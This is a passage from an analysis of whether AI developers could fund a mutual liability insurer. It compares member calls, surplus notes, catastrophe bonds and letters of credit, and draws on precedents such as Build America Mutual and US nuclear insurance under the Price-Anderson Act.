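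Carson, Forster and McNamara (1998), in *Changes in Ownership Structure*, found that the life insurers that converted had more surplus relative to their assets than the mutuals that did not, and that those with more spare cash were also more likely to convert. These findings fit the previous explanation less well, because a company short of money would have neither a large surplus nor spare cash. Carson and colleagues suggest that some conversions may have been attempts to take wealth that belonged to the members, or to stop managers from wasting it.

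A well-funded mutual might convert to shareholder ownership to buy competitors or enter new markets rather than to recover from a loss, so these studies offer little evidence about how a damaged mutual would raise money. A mutual can also convert partway by forming a mutual holding company. Members control the parent company, which owns a majority of an insurer that can sell its remaining shares to outside investors. A developers' mutual could choose this structure, but it would then depend partly on shareholders' capital.

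### New money after two disasters

Investors can quickly replace the capital insurers lose when they want to, as they did after the attacks of September 2001 and the hurricanes of 2005. After the 2001 attacks, they put in $28 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *After the Storm*. The article puts the losses at $20 billion, although other estimates of the insured losses are about twice as high.

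On 24 October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the large Bermuda insurer ACE announced plans to raise another $1 billion by selling 28.6 million shares at $35 each, according to Insurance Journal's *New Capital Boosts Bermuda’s Reinsurance Industry* (2001). Investors were responding to insurance prices, which in some cases had tripled or quadrupled. Euromoney's *Let the good times roll again* reported that insurers had raised $8 billion since the end of October and that Morgan Stanley expected at least $18 billion more within weeks.

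Much of the money went to new companies, which could charge the higher prices without having to pay old claims. The Royal Gazette's *Reinsurers, The New Wave* counted $13.0 billion of new capital in Bermuda, of which $8.9 billion went to nine new companies and $4.1 billion to existing ones.

The same thing happened in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina cost insurers three or four times the roughly $10 billion that computer models had suggested for such a storm. XL, another Bermuda insurer, planned to sell about $2.15 billion of shares to help cover a $2.33 billion capital shortfall, Insurance Journal reported. The credit rating agency Moody's looked at 14 listed Bermuda companies that together had lost more than $8.4 billion to catastrophes in the third quarter. They had already raised nearly $6 billion, or about 71 percent of those losses, according to PropertyCasualty360's *6B Capital Infusion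 for Bermuda Insurers* (2005). ACE and a smaller company, Max Re, each raised more than twice what they had lost after tax. By early December, insurers had raised over $15 billion, including $9 billion for start-ups, according to World Insurance Report's *Performance of European stocks overshadows their US and Bermudian counterparts in 2005* (2005).

These 14 companies replaced more of their capital in a few months than the average American stock insurer in Drexler and King's study did in three years. Large listed insurers with customers around the world can evidently raise money much faster than ordinary stock insurers.

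No mutual could have sold shares as ACE and XL did, but one of the biggest, State Farm, was an investor in 2001. It supplied $200 million of the $500 million that RenaissanceRe, a Bermuda company, needed to start a reinsurer called DaVinci Re. A mutual with a large surplus can therefore benefit from a shortage of insurance by investing in stock companies, but this example does not show how a mutual that had lost most of its surplus would have recovered.

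Shareholders do not always provide new capital when it is needed, either. *Capital and Value of Risk Transfer* notes that distressed firms find it "virtually impossible" to raise outside equity, because the new money would often go to existing creditors. After a fire in New York in 1835 wiped out most of the city's stock insurers, property owners formed mutuals to replace them. Laux and Muermann cite this as evidence that mutuals have an advantage after a disaster when stock markets are poorly developed.

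The money investors put into insurers in 2001 also provided little cover for terrorism, which had caused the losses, because insurers were excluding it at the same time. After an AI disaster, investors might likewise put billions into insurers that refused to cover AI.

### Starting and refilling a developers' mutual

Most of the mutuals in these studies were far smaller than the one AI developers would need. Paying one full claim under Trout's proposal would take $2 billion, almost 50 times the assets of the median mutual in Drexler and King's study. The average mutual's comfortable capital is therefore poor evidence that a new mutual could raise what it needed.

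The history of new mutuals is discouraging here. Research by George Zanjani, which Laux and Muermann cite, found that between 1900 and 1949, founders tended to choose the mutual form in states that required little initial capital from mutuals but a lot from stock insurers. Many mutuals could open because the law let them start with less money. Trout's plan would remove that advantage by requiring an "A" rating and policies of $2 billion or more.

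AI developers, however, can sell their own shares and pass the money on to the mutual, which ordinary policyholders cannot do. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, so a first payment of $400 million would be less than 0.3 percent of that. The members' shareholders would then be financing the mutual indirectly. The largest developers could afford to contribute but might choose not to. Smaller ones might not be able to, unless the mutual set contributions according to size.

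Refilling the mutual after a disaster would be harder. If it paid out its entire $2 billion and recovered at the average rate for mutuals, it would regain only $400 million in three years. At the average rate for stock insurers, it would regain $800 million. Neither amount would cover a second full claim, and both rates come from insurers that still had thousands of other customers paying premiums.

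Members could rebuild the mutual's capital faster by paying in more, through a member call if their contracts required one. But the disaster would probably have lowered their own share prices, making the money more expensive to raise. A stock insurer that covered only AI developers could ask outside investors instead. In 2001 and 2005, investors in insurers expected high premiums from property owners all over the world. Five developers paying a total of $800 million a year would be much less attractive to investors, particularly if one of them had just caused a $2 billion loss.

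## What can stand in for share capital

A mutual that cannot sell shares can raise money for a large claim in other ways. Its members can pay in more, before or after the loss. Outsiders can lend to it, reinsure it or, as a last resort, buy it. Most of these methods leave much of the loss with the members in the end.

| Substitute | When the money arrives | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retained surplus | Over many years | Members, who would otherwise have received it |
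| Entry contributions | Before the first policy | The members who paid them |
| Member calls | After the loss | Members who can still pay |
| Surplus notes | When lenders buy them, ideally before a loss | Members, through later premiums; lenders if the mutual closes |
| Preferred or deferred shares without votes | When investors buy them, ideally before a loss | Those investors |
| Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds | After the loss | Reinsurers and bond investors |
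| Conversion to a stock company | Long after members decide to convert | Members, who give up ownership; new shareholders bear later losses |

### Rebate or reserve

A mutual usually builds capital from the money left over at the end of a good year, which members can take out or leave in. *UK Mutual Insurers and the Drive for Growth* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists lower premiums, wider cover and cash payments among the ways to take it out. Leaving it in makes sudden premium rises and forced asset sales less likely later.

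A hypothetical AI mutual shows how sharply the two aims conflict. Five developers each buy a $2 billion limit and pay 8 percent of it, or $160 million a year. Costs take a tenth of the premiums, the fund earns 4 percent a year, and nobody makes a claim. Ignoring tax, the mutual adds $720 million to its fund at the end of each year. After n years the fund holds, in millions of dollars:

720 × (1.04ⁿ − 1) / 0.04

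The fund reaches $2 billion, enough for one full claim, in about 2.7 years. Payments come at the end of each year, so it gets there with the third payment. It reaches $10 billion, enough for all five members to claim in full, in about 11 years, and $20 billion, the most commercial cover that Trout thinks any company has, in about 19 years.

Members who took some of the money back each year would wait longer.

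| Share of the $720 million that members take back each year | Each member's yearly payment after the rebate | Time to reach $2 billion | Time to reach $10 billion | Time to reach $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160 million | 2.7 years | 11 years | 19 years |
| Half | $88 million | 5 years | 19 years | 30 years |
| All | $16 million | Never | Never | Never |

In this example, members would get the lower premiums that Trout expects from a mutual only after the fund is full. Once the fund held $2 billion, its yearly earnings of $80 million would cover the mutual's costs, and the mutual could return all $800 million of premiums in a year without claims. Until then, members would pay the same 8 percent that commercial insurers quoted. If they wanted enough money for five claims, they would pay that rate for about 12 years before the first full rebate.

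A claim could easily come while the fund is still building up. If each developer had an independent 1 in 100 chance of a full claim each year, the chance of at least one claim would be about 14 percent over three years and 45 percent over 12 years. Each full claim would take $2 billion out of the fund, which is almost three years of saving.

Members would probably disagree about how much to keep. A developer that needed cash for computing power, or planned to leave, would prefer rebates. One worried about its next model would prefer a larger fund. With one vote each, three members who wanted cash could outvote the other two. Trout's requirement of an "A" rating would limit how much they could take.

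An insurer with a large surplus can pay dividends that exceed its income. SAIF, an insurer that the state of Oregon set up to cover workplace injuries, is not a mutual but also pays dividends to policyholders. SAIF's *Condensed Statutory Statement of Income and Surplus* for 2025 shows dividends of $50.0 million, three times its income of $16.6 million before dividends. In 2024 it paid $59.9 million even though it had lost $5.0 million before dividends. The two years of dividends came to about 5 percent of the $2.1 billion surplus SAIF held at the start of 2024, a cushion that a new AI mutual would not have.

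### Paying in before or after the loss

Members could avoid the wait by contributing $400 million each at the start, which would give the mutual $2 billion before it sold a policy. If a developer could earn 8 percent on that money elsewhere and the fund earned 4 percent, the developer would give up $16 million a year. That is a tenth of its premium, so it is a modest amount for a large developer.

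Changes in membership are harder to handle. If the five founders never took a rebate and never had a claim, the fund would hold $8.6 billion after ten years, or $1.7 billion for each founder, even without initial contributions. A sixth developer that then joined at the same premium would be protected by money it had not helped to save. An entry charge of $1.7 billion would put it level with the founders, but few young companies could pay that much. If departing members could take their share, several might leave after a near miss and drain the fund, but if they could not, some developers would hesitate to join.

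New mutuals are rare in Britain, partly because of the cost of starting one. The youngest British mutual insurer that still sells new policies to consumers received its licence in 1988, according to the Bank of England's *Mutuals landscape report 2025* (2025). British regulators have licensed 41 new insurers since 2018 through a unit that helps start-ups. The Bank notes that a new mutual must hire staff, build its systems and find customers with limited ability to raise capital. It also mentions a few recent mutual reinsurers. Unlike consumers, AI developers can write $400 million cheques, so the British record shows how hard it is to start a mutual without rich founders.

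Members could instead keep their money and promise to pay if a claim came. Suppose one of the five developers owed $2 billion for a disaster just after the first year's premiums had arrived. The fund would hold $720 million, so the mutual would have to collect the other $1.28 billion from its members. If that developer could not contribute, the other four would pay $320 million each, twice their yearly premium. If the same claim came after the second year's premiums, they would pay about $133 million each, and after the third year's, the fund could pay the whole claim.

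Calls on members suit the first few years, when the fund is small, and the period after a disaster has emptied it. They cost members nothing until the mutual needs the money. Liability claims also take time to settle, so a mutual could often collect a call in instalments. But members would have to pay after a disaster that might have hurt all of them, and some might dispute the claim or the size of their share.

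### Borrowing from an outside investor

Build America Mutual, or BAM, is the best-documented recent case of a mutual that started with money from outside its membership. It opened in 2012 to insure municipal bonds, the debts that American towns, school districts and water utilities sell to investors. If a town misses a payment, BAM pays the bondholders. The towns are its members and owners.

Its capital came from White Mountains, an insurance and investment group, through HG Global. HG Global bought $503 million of surplus notes from BAM, and its 2025 annual report describes how the arrangement has worked since. Surplus notes rank behind policyholders' claims, and BAM needs the consent of New York's insurance regulator before paying any principal or interest. It has to request consent only when its remaining capital would still support its policies, its business plan and its AA rating from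 S&P.

BAM has repaid the money slowly. At the end of 2025 it still owed $491 million, only $12 million less than it had borrowed 13 years earlier. Of that, $277 million was principal and $214 million was unpaid interest. BAM paid $35 million during 2025, but about $30 million of new interest accrued. The interest rate has been 10 percent since July 2024. White Mountains, the lender, valued the whole debt at $339 million, about 69 cents on the dollar.

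BAM also raises capital from members through their premiums. Historically, about 55 percent of each premium has been a "member surplus contribution", which goes into BAM's capital, and the rest is the price of the risk. If a town paid a $100 premium, $55 would go into BAM's capital. Of the remaining $45, about $27 would go to HG Global's reinsurance company, HG Re, and BAM would keep about $18.

HG Re pays the first losses on the bonds it reinsures, up to 15 percent of the amount outstanding on each. If a town defaulted on a $20 million bond, HG Re would pay the first $3 million. Its total obligation cannot exceed the assets in two trusts, which held $1,007 million at the end of 2025. But $284 million of that was BAM's own surplus notes and the interest on them, which would give BAM no cash to pay bondholders. That left about $722 million to pay them.

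An investor can have a great deal of influence over an insurer without holding shares in it. HG Global can nominate two candidates for BAM's board. Until July 2024, accounting rules required White Mountains to include BAM's results in its own accounts. White Mountains owned none of BAM, but the rules treated it as having the power to direct BAM's most important activities. AI developers that borrowed on similar terms might have to give an outsider a say in how they insured one another.

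The rating agencies disagree about BAM's strength. S&P rates it AA, while Weiss Ratings' *Build America Mutual Assr Co* (2025) rates it E. Weiss cites operating losses in each of the previous five years, an average return on equity of −18.9 percent, and a largest single-risk exposure of more than three times BAM's capital, although it considers BAM's long-term capitalisation strong. Some of the losses may reflect BAM's design, if members' surplus contributions go straight into capital without counting as income.

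#### What notes would cost an AI mutual

An AI mutual would need about four times as much as BAM borrowed, but it would also have much more income relative to its debt. Suppose the hypothetical mutual sold $2 billion of surplus notes at BAM's 10 percent and kept that money invested at 4 percent. If no member made a claim and the regulator approved the payments, it could use its $720 million a year to repay nearly all of the notes in three years while still holding $2 billion. Its members would then be about $260 million worse off than if they had saved the same premiums without borrowing, but the mutual could have paid a full claim from the first day.

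Lenders would probably want more than 10 percent interest. BAM insures the debts of towns that can raise taxes, and most of those towns are very unlikely to default. If each AI developer had a 1 in 100 chance of a claim each year, the mutual would have about a 5 percent chance each year of having to use the noteholders' money to pay one. Even at 20 percent interest, the mutual could repay the notes in four years if it had no claims, but it would pay more than $1 billion in interest.

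A claim in the first year would use up the borrowed $2 billion, and the members' future premiums would have to repay the lenders as well as build a new fund for the next claim. So the notes give the members more time to cover the loss, but the members still bear it. If the members left and the mutual closed, the lenders would lose most of their money. They would therefore want the members to promise not to leave, or to guarantee part of the debt.

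The notes could also lead managers to gamble, as Drexler and King suspect some heavily indebted mutuals did after losses. A regulator could reduce that danger by requiring the AI mutual to keep the money raised from the notes in government bonds.

### Passing the loss to outsiders

A mutual can buy reinsurance or a catastrophe bond for all its members together. BAM did so in 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2025 through Fidus Re, a Bermuda company that sells notes to investors and uses the money to reinsure BAM. KBRA (2025), a credit rating agency, rated the fourth issue AA. Investors in that issue can lose their principal, but will otherwise get it back by January 2037.

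The notes begin to pay only after BAM's losses on a fixed group of bonds over 12 years reach a threshold. Artemis' *One of BAM’s Fidus Re financial guarantee ILS gets ratings revised* gives the thresholds as $135 million for the 2021 issue, $110 million for 2022 and $190 million for 2025. KBRA expects losses to stay below all three even under stress.

An AI bond would lack two features that reassure Fidus Re's investors. The bonds BAM insures come from many separate towns with long financial records, so KBRA can estimate how many will default. The towns also repay their debts over time, so the investors' risk shrinks every year. An AI mutual would have few members, and they would probably release more capable models each year, so the risk might well grow during the life of the bond.

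A shared bond would also cost more than a bond for one developer if any member's first claim could trigger it. Reti and Weil assumed an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. Five developers with an independent 1 in 100 chance of a claim would produce an expected loss of about 5 percent. The same formula then gives a coupon of 25 to 35 percent:

5% + (4 to 6) × 5% = 25% to 35%

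A $500 million bond, the top of Reti and Weil's estimate for a first market, would cost the mutual $125 million to $175 million a year. In the example of a claim after one year, it would reduce the call on each of the other four members from $320 million to about $230 million. That is a poor bargain for developers who could easily pay the larger call, although the bond might cost less if investors who bought many such bonds accepted a lower coupon.

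The mutual would get better value by placing the bond above its own fund, so that investors lost money only after the members' $2 billion was used up. If the developers' risks were independent, the chance of two full claims in one year would be only about 1 in 1,000. Investors would worry more about a fault that several developers shared, and would price the bond according to how likely they thought that was.

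Ordinary reinsurance contracts often last a year, so a reinsurer can refuse to renew after a loss, when the mutual's own fund is empty. BAM avoided this problem by using HG Re, a reinsurer with no other customers. Their agreement has no end date, although they can renegotiate the terms every five years. If they cannot agree, arbitrators decide, and if BAM dislikes the result, it may buy HG Re. An AI mutual would need an investor willing to make a similarly long commitment to an untested risk.

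### Shares without control

Britain tried to give mutuals something closer to shares with the *Mutuals' Deferred Shares Act 2015*, which let the government create a new kind of share that mutual insurers could sell to outside investors. The mutual would repay the investors only if it closed and had paid its other creditors in full, or if the regulator consented. That would make the money almost as permanent as ordinary share capital, and more permanent than surplus notes with a repayment date.

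No British mutual has sold any mutual deferred shares. The Act needed detailed regulations, and the government asked for comments on a draft in August 2016. According to HM Treasury's *Mutual deferred shares* (2018), none of the nine respondents, who included insurers, accountants and trade associations, knew of a mutual that planned to issue the shares. Most said that mutuals could not make plans until the government had settled other questions, especially about tax.

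Mutual insurers said they would issue the shares only if the shares counted as Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind under European insurance rules, and if issuing them did not change how the government taxed the mutual. Officials could not design a share that met both conditions, so in October 2018 the government dropped the regulations.

Regulators value Tier 1 capital because an insurer in trouble can stop paying investors, but that is also the feature most likely to put investors off. One respondent feared a "tipping point" at which a mutual had so many outside shareholders that it no longer looked like a not-for-profit body. Respondents also listed costs such as legal advice and keeping a share register, and one thought the shares would suit only a very small number of mutuals.

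The Bank of England reached a similar view of new instruments in 2025. It noted that a few insurers saw the law as a barrier to managing their capital. But the larger mutuals had already borrowed in public debt markets, and small ones would probably find a new kind of share too expensive and complicated. The Bank still offered to work with mutuals and the government on the idea.

Investors' votes would be an extra problem for a developers' mutual. Under the *Mutuals' Deferred Shares Act 2015*, regulations would have had to limit anyone who was a member only because they held deferred shares to one vote. That limit protects policyholders' control of a mutual with a million members, but in a mutual of five developers, six investors could still outvote them. To keep control, the founders would have to sell shares without votes, and investors would presumably want a higher return for giving up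 any say over a company that insures such an unfamiliar risk.

American developers would have little use for the British law, but they could try something similar in Bermuda, where a group captive can be an ordinary company with several classes of shares. A risk retention group probably could not do the same, because federal law requires all its owners to be insured members.

### Becoming a stock company

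If nothing else works, a mutual can convert to a stock company and sell shares. Mayer Brown says difficulty raising capital was one reason several British mutuals gave up their status or merged in the late 20th century. Members and regulators usually have to approve a conversion, which takes time, so it cannot help with a claim due next month.

A mutual that converted after a disaster would also have to sell shares when it was least attractive to investors, with five customers, an empty fund and a recent $2 billion claim. A law requiring developers to insure would make it more attractive, because its customers would have to buy cover from somebody. For the same reason, the new shareholders could charge developers high premiums, and the developers would no longer receive the surplus or elect the board on their own.

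A mutual's lenders could become its new owners, without anyone having to find new investors. The Bank of England is discussing plans of this kind with large building societies, which are mutual lenders, in case one fails. An AI mutual could similarly issue surplus notes that turn into shares if its capital falls below a set level. This would cancel the debt and keep the insurer open, but it would bring in no new cash, so the insurer would still need money to pay the next claim.

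### The price of having $2 billion ready

The substitutes differ greatly in price. The table compares the five hypothetical developers' combined yearly cost of having $2 billion available from the first day. It includes letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the mutual on demand if a member does not.

| Source of the $2 billion | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of credit behind member calls | The bank charges 1 percent | $20 million |
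| Entry contributions | Members could earn 8 percent elsewhere; the fund earns 4 percent | $80 million |
| Surplus notes | Lenders accept 10 percent; the fund earns 4 percent | $120 million in the first year |
| Catastrophe bonds | A coupon of 25 to 35 percent | $500 million to $700 million |

Only the bonds would permanently shift losses from members to investors. Under the cheaper methods, members would keep the risk and could expect claims averaging about $100 million a year. Even counting those claims, the bonds would cost several hundred million dollars a year more. Reti and Weil estimate that the bond market could not supply $2 billion at first either.

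This comparison gives large developers a strong reason to pay the first few billion dollars themselves. It also makes calls look like the natural choice, as long as members pay them.

### Reaching the stock market through members

The best reply to the worry about a mutual's capital is that the mutual does not need to sell shares if its members can raise tens of billions of dollars by selling theirs. Investors might refuse to buy shares in an insurer with five risky customers, but many want shares in those customers. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation before it filed to go public.

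The sums in the example are small for such a company. A $320 million call would be about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's value at that price. If a disaster wiped out 90 percent of that value, the company would have to sell shares worth about 0.3 percent of what was left. If four developers split a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $5 billion, or about 0.5 percent of $965 billion. A fall in share prices would make a call more painful but would not prevent a large member from paying.

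AI companies would also be able to raise money faster once they were listed. A private company has to negotiate with investors each time, while a listed one can often sell shares within days. ACE announced its $1 billion sale six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list in September 2026.

The reply is much weaker for small developers. A company worth $5 billion would have to sell shares worth more than 6 percent of its value to pay $320 million, or about a quarter of its value if its share price had fallen by three-quarters. Setting calls in proportion to size would help, but the largest members would then carry most of the group's risk.

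Being able to pay does not oblige a developer to pay. A stock insurer already holds its shareholders' money when a disaster happens, and regulators restrict how much it can return to them. A developer plans to use its shareholders' money for other purposes. Its directors would have to spend $320 million on the victims of a competitor's mistake, perhaps while the developer was being sued too. They might argue that the competitor had broken the mutual's safety rules, that the policy did not cover the event, or that another member should pay more.

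Anthropic has already given uncapped indemnities, so agreeing to a call with a fixed maximum would not be an unusual commitment. But customers who hold an indemnity can sue to enforce it, and Anthropic wants their future business. A mutual would need equally good ways to make its members, who are rivals, pay their calls.

#### Letters of credit

A letter of credit lets the mutual collect from a member's bank instead of from the member. If each of the five developers arranged a $400 million letter, the mutual could collect the full $2 billion by presenting all five to the banks. The banks would have to pay even if a member, including the one that caused the disaster, objected or had gone bankrupt. They would then try to recover the money from the members.

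At an assumed fee of 1 percent, each letter would cost $4 million a year. A bank might charge a young or unprofitable developer far more, or demand security for the full amount. It might also refuse to renew the letter when its customer got into difficulty. The mutual could protect itself by requiring the right to draw the full amount if a bank declined to renew.

#### Posted collateral

Members could put safe assets in a trust that the mutual could use if they missed a call. This is how HG Re backs its promise to BAM. If a developer could earn 8 percent elsewhere, a $400 million trust earning 4 percent would cost it about $16 million a year, the same as an entry contribution. But the developer would still own the assets, and could take them back once it had left and its old policies could no longer produce a claim.

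The choice of assets matters more than the size of the trust. If developers posted their own or one another's shares, the collateral would lose value in the same disaster that led the mutual to call on it. HG Re's trusts have a milder version of this problem, since more than a quarter of their assets are claims on BAM itself. Government bonds or cash would avoid it.

#### A legal duty

A statute could require every frontier developer to pay its share of a call, as American law requires of reactor operators. Members would pay nothing until a disaster happened, and a developer could not avoid paying by resigning from the mutual just beforehand. Lawmakers could also bar a developer that refused to pay from training or selling frontier models. Trout's proposed insurance law would have some of this effect without a separate rule, because if the mutual expelled a developer for not paying, that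 developer could not legally operate without other cover.

A mutual could safely rely on a statutory duty to pay calls of a few hundred million dollars if its members were large developers. Small developers would also need to provide letters of credit or collateral, because they might not have the money when a call came. That would make membership more expensive relative to their size, even though they are the least able to afford it.

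## The nuclear industry's experience

Supporters of an AI mutual often cite America's nuclear industry as a precedent. Reactor owners have a mutual insurer with about $4 billion of capital, but it mainly pays for damage to their own plants. If an accident harmed the public, commercial insurers would pay first, and then the law would require the owners of every reactor to contribute.

### Who pays when an accident harms the public

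The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs claims by people whom a reactor accident injures or drives from their homes. Utilities had largely refused to build reactors unless they could buy affordable insurance, so Congress limited their liability and arranged for the money to pay it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces the system. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the money would now come from three places in turn:

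1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of US insurers and reinsurers.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess through a member call, which the industry names a retrospective premium. Each reactor's share can reach about $158 million, plus a 5 percent surcharge if a court finds that claims may exceed the available money.
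3. If that runs out, Congress must decide whether to provide more.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) adds the first two layers together and gets $15.5 billion. The surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

In a $5 billion accident, ANI would pay the first $500 million and the reactor owners would pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident would owe the same amount per reactor as the other owners. The charge therefore gives an owner no more reason to care about safety at its own plant than at any other company's.

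The owners would pay in instalments. A 2005 law capped these at $15 million per reactor per year in 2003 dollars, adjusted for inflation, according to the US Energy Department's *Price-Anderson Indemnification*. Constellation, the largest American reactor owner, could owe about $3.5 billion for one accident but no more than $520 million in a year, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* in its 2025 accounts. Those figures imply that the cap has risen to about $25 million per reactor, which would bring in roughly $2.3 billion a year from the whole industry. Victims of the worst accident the scheme covers might wait almost seven years for the last of the money. The Act, as published by OpenJurist, also allows the NRC to reduce an owner's yearly payment case by case.

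Constellation's share is more than a fifth of the second layer, so the scheme depends on fewer companies than one might expect from the number of reactors. The layer also shrinks by $158 million whenever a reactor leaves the scheme.

### What commercial insurers contribute

ANI charged an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the $500 million limit. Insurers quoted Trout rates of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for AI developers, which is 20 to 33 times as high. One reason to compare these rates cautiously is that ANI describes the $500 million as a single limit for the whole life of the policy, so a claim in one year leaves less for later years.

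The pool has had decades to study its customers. Its engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. J. E. Gudgel, whose research Trout cites, found that these surcharges tend to match the NRC's reports and the industry's confidential safety scores. Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers put the chance of serious core damage at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year of operation, while a government study had estimated 1 in 20,000. Later accident records suggested that the insurers were closer. Premiums also cover costs and profit, so the inferred figure probably overstates the risk that insurers saw, but they were evidently more cautious than the government's experts.

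Almost 70 years of experience has made nuclear liability cheap to insure, but it has not made commercial insurers willing to offer much more cover. After inflation, ANI's maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957. Its $500 million limit is also about where Trout found that cover for AI developers runs out.

The pool can also return money to its customers, as a mutual does. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, lists both the premiums and the refunds under the pool's "industry credit rating plan". This supports Doherty and Dionne's point that an insurer need not be a mutual to refund customers after good years.

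### How the Act limits and channels liability

The $16.3 billion caps what the industry owes for one accident, though Constellation warns that Congress could impose further charges on reactor owners. The Act also channels liability, directing claims to one source of payment. Even if the manufacturer of a faulty valve were to blame for an accident, the reactor owner's insurance and the second layer would pay on its behalf. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers need not worry that one accident will produce claims under thousands of unrelated policies.

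Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently until the end of 2065. The NRC strongly endorsed it in a 2021 report to Congress, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). However, the cap is a choice about who bears the largest losses. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times the $16.3 billion cap, and after a similar American accident the victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

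Trout defends a cap on AI developers' liability in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He argues that because a company cannot pay more than it has, victims would be better off with compulsory insurance and a cap set well above the company's wealth than with unlimited liability. He doubts that a cap much greater than $200 billion, already about 12 times the nuclear limit, would make developers more careful, and expects that it would just make them reduce their activity.

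### The mutual that insures the reactors

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a separate company whose members are the utilities it insures. It started in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, to sell extra property insurance and insurance against accidental outages, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). Constellation says NEIL was formed in 1973, but that is probably when Nuclear Mutual Limited, an insurer that merged into NEIL in 1997, was formed.

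Trout argues that reactor owners formed a mutual only after Three Mile Island, although Congress had made them share liability in 1975. If Nuclear Mutual was already operating by then, the accident led them to expand their mutual insurance rather than create it. American owners did not form a mutual to cover harm to the public either before or after the accident.

#### What it pays for

NEIL pays for damage to its members' plants, for cleaning up the reactor and its site, for closing a plant early, and for income lost while a plant cannot run. After Three Mile Island, the NRC feared that an owner might be unable to afford the clean-up, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of on-site insurance for each site. NEIL is the only company that sells this insurance, and Constellation buys $1.5 billion of it per site.

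Policy names can be misleading. STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2002), a filing by a Texas plant, lists a NEIL policy for "Property and Decontamination Liability", where "liability" means the owner's duty to clean up its own site. Claims by the plant's neighbours go to ANI and the second layer.

#### Capital, refunds and calls

NEIL has $4.0 billion of capital and $5.3 billion of assets, according to Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd*. It aims to hold enough to pay two losses at the full policy limit. Its largest exposure to a single risk, after reinsurance, equals 43.1 percent of its capital, so two such losses would use about 86 percent. Weiss Ratings calls the single-risk exposure excessive, but it is close to what NEIL's stated aim implies. AM Best rates NEIL "A" and in 2026 gave the rating a positive outlook. Trout wants the law to require an "A"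 rating of an AI mutual.

NEIL shows that a mutual with few corporate members can build billions of dollars of capital without selling shares. But it has had more than 40 years to do so, and in that time no member has had a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island. ANI's members, which are commercial insurers, also help by reinsuring part of NEIL's property cover.

NEIL returns some of its surplus to members. Constellation received $59 million for 2023, $44 million for 2024 and an estimated $114 million for 2025. Investment income pays for much of this, and more than half of NEIL's investments are shares. Weiss Ratings counts operating losses in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. AM Best attributes the 2024 underwriting loss mostly to wildfires, which have little to do with reactors. It reports that NEIL makes an underwriting profit in most years before distributions to members.

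After a very large loss, NEIL could stop these payments and call on each member for up to ten times its annual premium. Constellation's calls could reach about $297 million a year. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or provide security, such as a letter of credit. NEIL has never made a call.

#### Is NEIL a model for AI liability?

NEIL is a good model for a mutual that insures its members' own property. An equivalent for AI companies would pay to rebuild a burnt data centre, but supporters of an AI mutual are proposing liability insurance.

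A reactor owner knows roughly what its plant is worth when it chooses a coverage limit. It can also see the damage soon after an accident, and it has a strong incentive to report the loss promptly because it receives the payout. A liability insurer has none of these advantages. Courts set the damages, which may bear no relation to the value of anything the policyholder owns, and a member that causes harm may prefer to dispute it or keep quiet.

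The closest American equivalent to an AI liability mutual is the second layer of nuclear liability coverage. It has no capital, and its members did not design it. ANI administers it under a law that determines who belongs, how much each member must pay and the limits of their obligation. An AI version would need legislation more than it would need an insurance company.

Europe has a closer precedent in European Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Industry (ELINI), a members' insurer that does cover harm to the public. ELINI's *Annual Report 2025* lists as members EDF of France, Fortum of Finland, several Swedish and Swiss reactor companies, and some in Canada and South Africa. Nuclear companies can evidently form a liability mutual, but ELINI works under national laws that channel claims to the operator, and its existence does not show whether members would stay and pay after a catastrophe.

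### What Three Mile Island tested

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The insurance pools had money available for local people by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left and asked them to return any unspent money. The families returned several thousand dollars. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

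The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available from the first layer at the time of the accident, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. The second layer already existed, but nobody had to pay into it then or has had to since.

Insurers paid the operator $300 million under its property cover, more than four times the cost of the public's liability claims. An AI developer's liability could easily exceed its property losses, since a model that helped somebody attack a power grid might leave the developer's own computers undamaged.

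The accident is therefore good evidence that commercial insurers can pay many small claims quickly when the law has settled in advance who is responsible, but it provides no evidence about how calls would work. An owner billed $158 million per reactor might pay without argument because it needs its licence, or it might go to court. If the owner is a limited liability company, its parent usually isn't liable for its debts. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examines what this might mean for second-layer payments. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent responsible.

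### Inspection and peer pressure

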